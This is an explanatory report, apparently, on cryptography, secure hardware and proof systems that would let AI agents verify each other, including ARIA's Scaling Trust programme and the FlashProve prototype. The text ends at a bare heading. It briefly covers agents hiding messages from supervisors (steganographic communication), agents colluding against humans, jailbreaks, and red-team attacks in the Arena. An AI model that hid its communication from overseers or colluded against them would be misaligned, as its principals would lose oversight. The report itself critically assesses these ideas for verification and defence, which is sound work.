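# Programmable cryptography and secure hardware for coordination between AI agents

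## The tools, and what they are meant to do for AI agents

Programmable cryptography is a family of methods for protecting an entire computation or proving that it was done correctly, whereas earlier cryptography protected a message or verified a signature. Secure hardware serves similar purposes with special processors that keep a program and its data out of reach of whoever runs the machine. Both matured in other fields, especially cryptocurrency. Researchers now propose using them for dealings between AI agents, which are AI systems that send messages, make purchases and operate other software on someone's behalf.

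That someone, a person or an organisation, is the agent's principal. Two agents with different principals may fail to make a deal that would benefit both, because neither can check the other. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, describes a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a supplier. The agents that reply may represent fraudsters with nothing to sell, and the manufacturer's agent cannot tell because it has no shared history or reputation to consult. An honest supplier has records that would show it is genuine. In CCTI's version of the example, in *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, those records are confidential, and the supplier is also unsure whether the buyer is serious.

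So the manufacturer's agent does not know whether the supplier's statements are true, what software it is talking to, or whether the supplier will deliver after agreeing a deal. Firms handle this today through certification bodies and inspections; Kleppmann mentions flying someone out to look at the factory. The air fare is minor for a large contract, but it would make a deal between two agents for a few hundred pounds' worth of parts uneconomic.

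### The perfect intermediary

Suppose both agents could give their secrets to an incorruptible third party, which would run whatever computation they had agreed on, announce the result and forget the rest. Nick Szabo drew this arrangement in a 1997 essay, *The God Protocols*, beside a drawing of a "mathematically trustworthy protocol" that would do the same job without the third party. *Programmable Cryptography (Part 1)*, an essay by the pseudonymous gubsheep for the research group 0xPARC, reproduces both drawings.

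Cryptographers still define security by this comparison. A protocol is secure if an attacker who takes part in it can learn and do no more than the same attacker could with the perfect intermediary. Even a protocol that meets this demanding definition shares two problems with the perfect intermediary that better mathematics cannot remove. An agent can lie to the intermediary, which computes on whatever it receives. The intermediary also announces the result, so anything others can deduce from it is no longer secret.

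No single tool replaces the intermediary outright. Each takes over a part of its work.

### Proving without showing

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. One example, a protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989, is simple enough to follow by hand.

All arithmetic here is modulo 23, meaning that after each multiplication we divide by 23 and keep the remainder. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Because the cycle has 11 values (2 has "order 11"), exponents matter only modulo 11. The prover has a secret number, 7, and publishes 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. Anyone can find this secret by checking the 11 powers in turn. In real use, the modulus has hundreds of digits, the list of powers is too long for any computer to search, and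 no published method for ordinary computers recovers the exponent in a reasonable time.

The prover now wants to show that it knows the exponent behind 13 without giving it away.

1. The prover picks a random number, 4, keeps it to itself, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, 3.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the random number: 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. It sends 3.
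4. The verifier compares two numbers. One is 2 raised to the response, 2³ = 8. The other is the opening number times the public value raised to the challenge, 16 × 13³. Since 13³ leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8, the two sides agree.

They agree because 2⁽⁴ ⁺ ³ ˣ ⁷⁾ equals 2⁴ × (2⁷)³. The verifier can compute the right-hand side from public numbers alone.

Agreement is evidence that the prover knows the secret, because anyone who can answer two different challenges after sending 16 can calculate it. The answer to the challenge 3 is 3. The answer to the challenge 5 would be 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. The answers differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so twice the secret equals 3 modulo 11, and the secret must be 7. Being able to calculate the secret is a fair definition of knowing it. A prover that doesn't know the secret can prepare for at most one challenge, so it passes one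 time in eleven here and practically never with numbers of realistic size. A prover must also never reuse its random number, because anyone who sees both answers could calculate the secret in the same way.

The exchange reveals nothing about the secret, because the verifier could have written all of it without the prover. The verifier could choose the challenge 3 and the response 3 first, then find the opening number that passes the check. That number must give 8 when multiplied by 12, so it is 16. This produces the same numbers as the real exchange, 16, 3 and 3, without any knowledge of the secret 7. The argument assumes that the verifier picks challenges at random, as the rules require. The live exchange is still convincing because the prover had to send 16 before it received the challenge.

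Schnorr's protocol proves only one kind of statement, knowledge of an exponent. gubsheep calls this special-purpose cryptography, in which a mathematician designs a protocol, and sometimes new mathematics, for a single operation. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone ran a program correctly on inputs that may stay secret, and it works for any program. Software first translates the program into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step was right, and the proof shows that the prover has numbers that satisfy them all. The proof is also non-interactive. The prover derives the challenge from its own opening message with a hash function, which scrambles the message in a way the prover can't control, so no verifier has to be present and anyone can check the proof later.

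This helps the supplier's agent, which could prove that a set of accounts signed by a bank shows more cash than debt without revealing the accounts. Kleppmann himself raises the objection that cryptography only relates numbers to other numbers, so it cannot directly check the state of a factory. The proof covers what the signed accounts contain, but their accuracy depends on the bank.

### Computing together on private numbers

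Multiparty computation (MPC) does a different part of the intermediary's work. It lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only the result.

Say three buyers' agents, A, B and C, want to know their total order for some part, because a large enough total earns a discount. They want to order 20, 35 and 15 units, but would rather not tell each other. They agree to calculate modulo 100. Each agent splits its order into three shares, choosing two at random and the third so that all three add up to the order. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two agents.

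| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's order | 61 | 83 | 76 | 20 |
| B's order | 12 | 40 | 83 | 35 |
| C's order | 90 | 7 | 18 | 15 |
| Column total | 63 | 30 | 77 | 70 |

Each agent adds up the column it holds and announces the total. The totals add up to 170, or 70 modulo 100, which is the sum of the orders. Agent A received only the number 12 from B, which fits any order from 0 to 99 equally well.

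MPC can hide no more than a perfect intermediary would. A knows its own order is 20, so it can deduce from the total that the other two ordered 50 between them. If A and B share their orders with each other, they can work out C's exactly. No protocol that announces the total can prevent this. The agents could instead compute only whether the total reaches 60, which would leak less but take more work. Agents can add shares without talking to each other, but a comparison needs multiplications, and in most protocols of this kind multiplying shared numbers requires the agents to exchange messages. Those exchanges account for much of MPC's overhead. The protocol also doesn't stop A from entering 40 instead of its real order.

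Homomorphic encryption lets a single party compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. The data's owner encrypts it and sends it to another party, who runs a program on the encrypted values and returns an encrypted answer that only the owner's key can open. In fully homomorphic encryption, as gubsheep defines it, that party can run any program and learns neither the data nor the output. The numbers from Schnorr's protocol partly show how this can work. In that example, 16 conceals the exponent 4 and 8 conceals the exponent 3. Multiplying 16 by 8 leaves a remainder of 13, which conceals 7, so someone can add 4 and 3 without seeing either. Real schemes add randomness, a decryption key and the ability to multiply the concealed numbers as well as add them, and supporting multiplication makes these schemes slow.

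This kind of encryption does not prove that the other party ran the right program. That requires a separate proof, and gubsheep expects the more ambitious systems to combine the two by using zkSNARKs over encrypted or shared computation.

### Fixing a value, fixing an act

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data while keeping it hidden. The owner can later reveal the data or prove things about it, but cannot change it. If two agents want to name a price at the same moment, each can add a long random string to its price, hash the two together and send the hash to the other. They then reveal their prices and strings, and each recomputes the other's hash to check that the price hasn't changed. Without the random string, an opponent could discover the price early by hashing every plausible price until one matched.

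A commitment only fixes data. An agent that dislikes how things are going can refuse to reveal what it committed to, and committing to a price doesn't make the agent pay it. A binding promise is a future action that a party has made itself unable to avoid, in a way others can check. To make one, the party has to give up control of whatever it needs to carry out the action. For instance, it can move the money to an account whose only key is inside a program that pays on delivery. It is hard to find a safe place for such a program, because whoever runs it could read the key or alter the code.

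Two cryptographic tools could, in theory, make promises binding. Witness encryption locks a message so that only someone with the solution to a given problem can open it. gubsheep's example is a prize fund that anyone with a proof of a particular theorem can unlock. Obfuscation scrambles a whole program so that others can run it without learning what is inside. Both are still far too inefficient to use, so practical binding promises rely on a blockchain, where many computers run the program in public, or on a secure chip.

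### Trusting a chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and data inside it. The processor isolates the protected program's memory, usually by encrypting it, and denies access to all other software, including the operating system. The operator can still turn the machine off.

A TEE is of little use to a distant party who cannot tell it from an ordinary computer imitating one, and remote attestation solves this problem. While the program loads, the chip computes a hash of the code, called its "measurement". The distant party sends a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old answer. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the manufacturer tied to the hardware. The distant party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then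 compares the measurement with the hash of code that it has read and approved. The first version of *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust*, from ARIA, a British research funder discussed below, describes the result as "proof that genuine hardware is loaded with specified software". The signed statement can also include an encryption key made inside the TEE, which lets the distant party send secrets that only the approved program can read.

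Of all the tools, this is the closest to a physical version of Szabo's intermediary. Two agents can agree on a program, check that the chip runs it, hand over their secrets and collect the result. But the signature only identifies the code, so a flawed program gets as valid an attestation as a sound one. Approving a small program is also not the same as approving a whole agent, with its model, instructions and tools. The guarantee also depends on a company and on a chip that an operator with a soldering iron may be able to attack.

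| Tool | Hides | Proves | Relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkSNARK | The prover's private inputs | That a stated program gave a stated result | Hard mathematical problems; in some schemes, an honest setup | Proving takes far more work than the computation itself; checking is quick |
| MPC | Each party's input from the others | Little to outsiders; stronger versions catch rule-breakers | A limit on how many parties collude | Many messages, with the parties online |
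| Homomorphic encryption | Data from the machine that computes on it | Nothing about which program ran | Hard mathematical problems; a safe key | Very heavy computing |
| Cryptographic commitment | A value until its owner opens it | That the value has not changed | A sound hash function or similar | Next to nothing |
| TEE with remote attestation | Code and data from the operator | Which code a genuine chip loaded | The chip's maker; resistance to physical attack | Near ordinary speed, on special chips |

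The revised edition, ARIA's *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust* (2026), draws a rule of thumb from this trade-off. Programmable cryptography is "not practical yet for many applications", while secure hardware is practical now but gives weaker guarantees. The thesis therefore recommends hardware where little money is at stake or where it is one defence among several. It recommends cryptography for high stakes, provided that the computation is light or the parties can tolerate the delay. This is a sensible starting point, but it considers the stakes of each deal separately. Someone who extracts a chip's attestation key can forge statements for every transaction that accepts that key, so an attacker could gain a large sum from ten thousand small deals.

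### Where the programme comes from

The tools predate the term "programmable cryptography". According to gubsheep's essay, the first general-purpose methods became practical for developers only in the roughly five years before it was written. The essay groups them under one name because gubsheep believes they will matter most in combination. It compares special-purpose cryptography to an alarm clock and programmable cryptography to a processor. Gubsheep anticipates social networks that run on no particular server and programs that nobody can stop or read. The essay occasionally mentions agents, but they are not its subject.

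AI agents became the focus with Scaling Trust, a programme of the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA). Kleppmann describes ARIA as a young British funding body modelled on DARPA, the American military research agency, but with a civilian remit. Alex Obadia, the programme's director, and the cryptographer Nicola Greco wrote its thesis, which ARIA published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026. The programme has a budget of nearly £50 million, according to its web page, *Scaling Trust*.

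ARIA argues that AI is collapsing what economists call transaction costs, the time and money spent finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. In that setting, it says, cryptography and secure hardware will let agents enter into more complex secure dealings with a wider pool of parties, and will make possible dealings that neither people nor traditional software could have had before.

The two claims need different evidence, and ARIA's own examples, which it presents as speculation, mostly illustrate the first. In one, agents arrange a privacy-preserving exchange of health data in seconds rather than days. Large pharmaceutical companies can already do this with lawyers and specialist cryptographers, but a small clinic can't afford to. In another, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a pollution fee for entering their street. The contract would be an ordinary one, but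 nobody would draft it today for a fee of two pence. In a third, agents find and pay each other directly, where today both would probably go through a platform that sets the rules and sees everything. That would change who holds power in a market more than what people can trade there.

Support for the second claim has to come from ARIA's "AI Advantage", a list of five things agents can do in their dealings that people cannot.

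Black-box access means seeing how another agent responds to inputs without seeing its code. Employers do something like this in job interviews, but a counterparty could interview an agent ten thousand times, each time from the same starting state and with no memory of the other interviews.

White-box access lets an agent read another agent's code and simulate how it will behave, which nobody can do with a human negotiator. This is useful only if the code the agent reads is the code that will later do the bargaining, so white-box access depends on attestation or some kind of proof.

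The entry that ARIA labels "credible commitments" covers binding promises. An agent might verifiably limit the actions it can take, or change its own goal. People already bind themselves with deposits, escrow accounts and court-enforced contracts, so much of what agents would gain here is speed and lower cost. One of ARIA's examples under this entry, verifiable forgetting, is something people cannot do. An agent could inspect a trade secret, make a decision, and then have its memory wiped. ARIA imagines a lender that examines an applicant's financial history, after which the applicant can know that the data is gone.

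Verifiable forgetting is the strongest candidate for something new, and ARIA's wording is loosest here. In its thesis, ARIA promises "cryptographic mechanisms" that prove deletion. But digital data can be copied, and proving that one copy is gone doesn't show that the others are. A related gap appears in gubsheep's essay: under current theory, even a program built with the most advanced of these methods could not be protected from copying. Proving that a secret is gone requires showing that it never left a closed environment. The TEE is the only practical tool that provides one, so verifiable forgetting is only as reliable as the chip. The first version of the thesis was more precise. It proposed a challenge in which two agents share private data through hardware that erases the data if the deal falls through.

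The remaining entries are skills of the agents themselves. Steganographic communication means hiding the true nature of a message from anyone supervising the exchange. ARIA lists this as an advantage without further comment, which is odd because the people shut out may be the agents' own principals, and elsewhere in the thesis ARIA worries that agents versed in cryptography could collude against humans. Generative security means writing a new security protocol on demand to suit a particular deal.

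Much of the plan depends on ARIA's assumption that coordination can be separated from intelligence and alignment, and ARIA expects to make progress even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned". This is sound from the counterparty's side, because a valid proof or a binding commitment holds regardless of which agent made it. It protects the agent's own principal less, since an agent can follow the protocol correctly and still agree to a terrible deal. The thesis acknowledges that talking to outsiders exposes an agent to persuasion and to jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model drop its rules. It asks for guardrails against both, but none of the tools in the table provides them.

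The money goes to open-source tools, fundamental research and a testing ground. The tools are meant to turn a user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiate a joint policy with the other party to a deal, choose or design a protocol that enforces it, and report back in a form the user can verify. The first teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include CCTI, whose grant Kleppmann puts at £2.4 million. Other teams on the list are working on TEE sandboxes for agents, watermarks in the movements of robots, and "self-proving" models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer.

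### The Arena

ARIA argues that nobody should rely on tools that haven't been tested against attackers, and it is building a place to test them. The Scaling Trust Arena, a physical space in the UK, should open in early 2027. AI agents there will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade with and pay one another, operate machines, and sell real goods and services. Most of the contest is about whose organisation does best, but red teams, whose job is to attack, will earn rewards for weaknesses they can demonstrate. ARIA's partners are Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design.

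ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), issued in March to find a builder for the Arena, set out an earlier plan that was more modest in form. It described a digital contest in October 2026, with robots and sensors to follow. The plan allowed for benchmarks, which an agent can take alone, and live challenges, in which every agent receives a task and security policies to follow, such as not leaking certain data. A red team's only task in a challenge is to make another agent break its policy. ARIA provisionally planned £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a grand prize of £1 million each season.

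The March document also sets out two scores for each agent, one for utility (did it complete the task?) and one for security (did it keep to its policies?). The cost of the job and performance across different challenges are secondary measures. ARIA separates utility from security because either is easy to achieve alone. An agent that never talks to anyone leaks nothing but is useless, while one that does whatever others ask may finish every task and give away its principal's secrets. ARIA thinks most agentic systems today are closer to the second kind. It accepts that the distinction disappears in the long run, since an insecure agent eventually stops being useful, but it wants to see both scores on one chart.

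Two separate scores do not determine whether a careful agent should rank above a productive one, and ARIA expected to refine the method with its partner and the contestants. The security score also counts only the breaches that somebody provokes and notices, so a season without a leak could result from weak red teams as easily as from secure agents. This is one reason the programme funds theory alongside the contest. The thesis requires formal guarantees as well as good results under attack.

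Some of the challenges under consideration test whether agents will use cryptography without being told to. In one, agents hold private lists and earn points for finding the entries their lists share, but lose points if any agent learns more than that. The best strategy amounts to private set intersection, a known form of multiparty computation. The rules do not mention encryption or proofs, so agents have to work out for themselves that they need it.

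## Proving which model gave an answer: FlashProve

An agent often relies on a model that somebody else runs. The manufacturer's agent might pay an online service to have a leading model review a contract, or a software supplier might claim that such a model searched its code and found no flaws. The agent sees only the reply. The service could have used a cheaper model and kept the difference in price, or an intruder on the server could have altered the text. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, warns that even high-quality text does not reliably show where it came from.

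Provable inference pairs a model's answer with a cryptographic proof that the stated model produced it. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems for blockchains. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it yet, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

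### From the weights to a proof

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Companies such as Anthropic keep their weights secret, so a client cannot rerun the model to check whether it gave an answer. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK to let the client check this without the weights. The journalist 孙 (2026) describes the protocol, based on the technical report, in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*.

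1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a cryptographic commitment to them.
2. The model answers the client's prompt in the ordinary way.
3. A separate machine later repeats the computation from the transcript. It records the intermediate results, including the matrix multiplications, rounding and nonlinear functions.
4. That machine generates a proof that the recorded numbers satisfy the model's equations, given the prompt, the committed weights and the reply.
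5. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. It needs neither the weights nor a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large models.

The proof hides the weights and the intermediate results, while the model's architecture stays public.

Steps 4 and 5 are hard because they involve so much arithmetic. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The *gkr sumcheck practitioner guide*, an online tutorial on a related proof system, puts the share at roughly 90%. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 68 billion small multiplications, too many to list in a proof. FlashProve relies on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a client verify a long sum without computing it.

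For example, suppose the provider claims that 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26, where 3 and 4 come from the prompt and 2 and 5 are weights. The expression 3 + x represents both inputs, because it equals 3 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1. In the same way, 2 + 3x represents both weights. The provider multiplies the two expressions and sends the result, 6 + 11x + 3x². The client checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 20, add up to 26. The client then picks a random x, say 7, where the provider's formula gives 230. At x = 7, the input expression equals 10 and the weight expression equals 23. Since 10 × 23 is also 230, the client accepts the sum.

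A provider that claimed 27 would have to send a false formula, such as 7 + 10x + 3x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27. At x = 7 this formula gives 224, and the client rejects it. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime and choose x from an enormous range, so a cheating provider has practically no chance of passing the check. For longer sums, each round halves the number of products, so 4,096 products need only 12 rounds.

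The client in this example could work out the 10, but not the 23, because it doesn't have the weights. The commitment lets the provider supply the 23 with a short proof that it was computed from the committed weights. An unmasked 23 would reveal a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system also has to mask such numbers.

According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks per proof. The BLAKE2 hash function supplies the client's random choices. The system relies on this hash function for its security and uses no elliptic-curve cryptography, which quantum computers could break.

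### Whole numbers and experts

The equations in such a proof have to hold exactly, but models normally use inexact arithmetic. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same prompt.

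FlashProve therefore converts its test model to integers, starting from a public version that stores each weight in 4 bits. An integer model still rounds, but in explicit steps that a proof can cover. For example, to prove that 347 divided by 100 gives 3 when the remainder is dropped, a prover can show that 347 = 3 × 100 + 47 and that 47 lies between 0 and 99.

The proof then applies to the integer model. If a provider serves the usual floating-point version, the two versions will sometimes pick different words when the choice is close, and an honest reply could fail the check. Sun lists this difference in arithmetic as one of the system's limits. A provider could avoid it by serving the integer model, if customers accept any loss of quality.

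The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). In its mixture-of-experts layers, a router sends each token to one of 128 sub-networks, called experts, and a further expert processes every token. The model uses about 17 billion weights per token, and the prover's work grows with the number of weights used. A conventional model of the same size would use all 400 billion, about 24 times as many.

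Leaving out the unused experts would let a dishonest provider send every token to whichever expert it preferred. The proof therefore also shows that the router chose correctly, without revealing the choice. The commitment still has to cover all the weights. These take up 232 GB and the GPU has only 80 GB of memory, so the prover keeps them in the host computer's memory and loads them in segments.

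### What one request costs

FlashProve takes about 58 seconds to prove a single 1,024-token request on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, with 24 CPU cores. Batching is more efficient because the requests share part of the work of checking the weights. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or roughly 110 tokens a second. A batch of 64 reached 123 tokens a second, but Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that, according to the project's guide, this setting is unreliable on 80 GB cards.

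Proving a batch of 24 requests takes 223 seconds of GPU time, or about 9.3 seconds per request. That is about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Without a proof, a request therefore takes about 0.13 seconds of GPU time. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the proof costs about 0.8 cents and the ordinary computation about a hundredth of a cent. At the heaviest load tested, vLLM was more efficient and the ratio rose to about 94.

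These ratios are for prefill, the phase in which a model processes a whole text at once. Generating a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, but the prover can process the finished transcript in one pass. For requests with long replies, the ratio of proving time to total serving time would therefore probably be lower.

The one-time commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, so it adds almost no time per request. The client downloads about 6.5 MB once and then 18.78 MB per request, several thousand times the size of the text that the proof covers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on one. Extra threads save little time, so an agent can do the check on a modest machine.

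A client could save money by asking for proofs of only some replies, chosen at random after it has received them. Proving one reply in a hundred would add about 72% to the ordinary cost of the whole service. A provider that used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies would go undetected through 50 such checks less than 1% of the time. Random checks suit a long relationship with many small requests, but they give little assurance to an agent about to act on one important answer.

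### Which words the proof covers

In the main test, each proof covered only the first output token. The figure of 110 tokens a second also counts prompt tokens, which made up most of the total. The rate for output tokens alone was about one every nine seconds.

The developers also tested proofs that check every token of a reply, and 孙 reports no measurable difference in proving time. This is plausible because a language model scores the next token at every position in a text, so a single pass over the finished transcript yields all the scores needed to check the reply. The rate in this test was 39.1 reply tokens a second, or roughly 360 per request if the batches were the same size as before.

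The proof confirms that the committed model gave a token the highest score at that point in the reply. Always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding. Many services instead choose at random among the high-scoring tokens to make the text more varied. To prove such a reply, the provider would also have to show that it drew the random numbers fairly, for instance from a seed that both sides had fixed in advance.

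For each request, the prompt and reply together can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. That is enough for a short question about one clause of a contract, but an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions alone can fill the space.

FlashProve also returns each reply immediately and proves it later on separate hardware. A client may therefore act on a tampered reply before finding out, and cannot retrieve information that a reply has leaked. An agent can protect itself by waiting for the proof before an irreversible step such as a payment. With a batch of 24, proving and checking alone take about four minutes.

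Anthropic suggests that a provider could also prove that a search found nothing. Before releasing code, for example, it could show that a given model had spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities and found none. At the measured rates, this would take nearly 1,000 requests and about two and a half hours on one H100. The client would download 18 GB of proofs and spend more than four and a half hours checking them. No single request could examine more than about 1,000 tokens of code and instructions, so the model could easily miss flaws that involve distant parts of a program.

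### What the Lean proofs establish

A subtle mistake in a zkSNARK's design could let a false proof through. The risk is greater here because Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the work, and Constantin reports that its choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean files make up 95.2% of the repository and total almost 400 MB, according to 杨.

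The Lean proofs establish three properties of the protocol. Completeness means that an honest provider's proofs pass. Soundness means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of passing a false proof. Zero knowledge means that the proofs keep the model's weights secret. FlashProve also includes a working verifier written in Lean and a proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow and serves as a reference for a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof.

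Agreement on test proofs doesn't guarantee that the C++ program will reject every false proof. Pogorelec also explains that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that the team does not promise that the three match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to read those definitions and decide whether they describe the intended system.

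None of the program that generates the proofs has been formally verified. This is a greater risk for the provider than for the client, because soundness, which protects the client, has to hold against any prover, including one written to cheat. If the provider's prover hid the intermediate values badly, the proofs could leak information about the weights while passing every check.

### Earlier proofs and cheaper checks

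Researchers had proved language-model inference before, but on smaller models or with far more computation. In 2024, the zkLLM system took about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, according to dcolley's survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026). *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) introduced a version of the DeepSeek model whose proofs stay the same size however long the computation, because each new proof also verifies earlier ones. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that verifies a language model's inference from end to end.

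The closest comparison is with VerInf, an open-source system that had already produced a proof for Llama 4 Maverick.

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer | One H100 with 24 CPU cores |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone, or 9.3 seconds each in a batch of 24 |
| Size of proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

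FlashProve's reported 5,500-fold speedup matches the ratio of 14.3 hours to 9.3 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, since an H100 is much more powerful than a DGX Spark, and part comes from batching. The roughly 5,000-fold reduction in proof size doesn't depend on the machine. It matters more to a client, which can download 19 MB for one answer but not 94 GB.

Statistical checks of model identity need far less computation than any of these proofs. In one common design, the provider sends a compact fingerprint of some of the model's intermediate values. The verifier runs the same model over the transcript and checks its own values against the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses such fingerprints to detect a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. Another method, Activation-DiFR, can detect from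 two output tokens whether a provider has cut the weights to 4 bits to save money. MATS, a research training programme, reports an AUC above 0.999 for this test, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen altered case above a randomly chosen honest one more than 999 times in 1,000.

These checks are the better choice for an open model if the client, or an auditor it trusts, can run the model. Outsiders cannot use them to check a secret model, because the verifier needs the weights. Their accuracy figures also come from known kinds of model substitution, whereas a sound proof system must withstand unknown kinds too.

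Other methods fall between statistical checks and full proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) relies on different models leaving different traces of intermediate values. Its protocol takes milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes, but it gives a weaker guarantee, which may be enough for audits. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) shows that a technique for hiding prompts from a provider can also check the provider's work with little overhead. Attested hardware is another low-overhead option for clients willing to trust the chip.

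### What the client still has to take on trust

A commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show which model they belong to. A dishonest provider could commit to a cheap model, advertise it as an expensive one and supply a valid proof with every reply. The client therefore needs independent evidence that the commitment belongs to the model it wants. An outside evaluator could provide this by testing the model, requesting proofs during the tests and publishing the commitment with the results. Participants at a meeting on AI verification, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), were particularly interested in this use, because an evaluation loses its value if the provider later serves a modified version.

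FlashProve also requires the client to have the full prompt. An agent checking a reply to its own question already has it. But if a supplier's agent wants to show a buyer that a respected model examined the supplier's accounts and judged them healthy, the buyer would have to see the accounts to check the proof. Keeping the accounts private would require a proof that hides the prompt as well as the weights.

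The proof doesn't show whether the contents of the prompt are true, even to a buyer who sees the whole prompt. An agent's prompt often includes the results of tool calls, such as a bank balance or a web page. If the supplier's agent invents a balance and the model reasons correctly from it, the proof is still valid. The supplier can also reword its question twenty times and present only the most flattering answer. The model can also make mistakes with accurate data, and the proof shows only which model gave the answer.

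Much of an agent is ordinary software outside its model. This software controls which tools the agent may use, makes its payments and applies its guardrails, and FlashProve proves nothing about it. An operator could disable the program that blocks suspicious payments, and every proof of the model's replies would still pass.

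## Showing that an agent runs the stated code: attested guardrails and execution records

The software outside an agent's model also supplies its standing instructions (the "system prompt") and stores its memory, and the operator could quickly change either. Remote attestation can cover this software if the program the chip measures includes it.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a basic version. Just before an agent runs, a monitor compares its model, tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses the request if anything differs. These checks assume that nobody has tampered with the machine. A full version would also measure the program file, its container (the package of software it runs in) and the host, and let a remote party check the results.

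### Attesting a whole agent

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has confidential drawings to send to the supplier's agent, and the supplier is willing to publish its agent's code.

1. The manufacturer reads the code, or relies on someone who has, and builds the program from it. The build must be reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file. Many build tools insert details such as the time, which would change the hash. The manufacturer notes the measurement it expects.
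2. The supplier loads the program into a TEE, where it creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the TEE, can open it.
3. The chip signs the usual report, with the measurement and the manufacturer's fresh random number, and adds a hash of the public key.
4. The manufacturer's agent checks the report and the key, and also that the chip's firmware is recent enough to lack known flaws. It then encrypts the drawings with the public key.

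*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) puts the key's hash in the signed report. Without it, the supplier could pass on a genuine report from the TEE, substitute its own key and read the drawings before forwarding them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds a public log of approved measurements to step 1, so an operator cannot secretly give one client a different version from everyone else's.

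A measurement taken at loading doesn't cover files that the agent opens later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how a Linux system can hash each file as a program opens it and add the result to a running record. Each new entry changes a value in a protected register, and the operator cannot return that value to an earlier one. A verifier can compare the hashes of tools and libraries with those of approved versions, but an agent's memory changes with every conversation, so it has no approved hash. For memory, the verifier can check only the code that controls what goes into it.

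Both agents can attest to each other. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which each agent's messages carry a commitment to its full software configuration, including its base model, any add-on weights and its tools. Other agents check this commitment before they let the agent join a shared task.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

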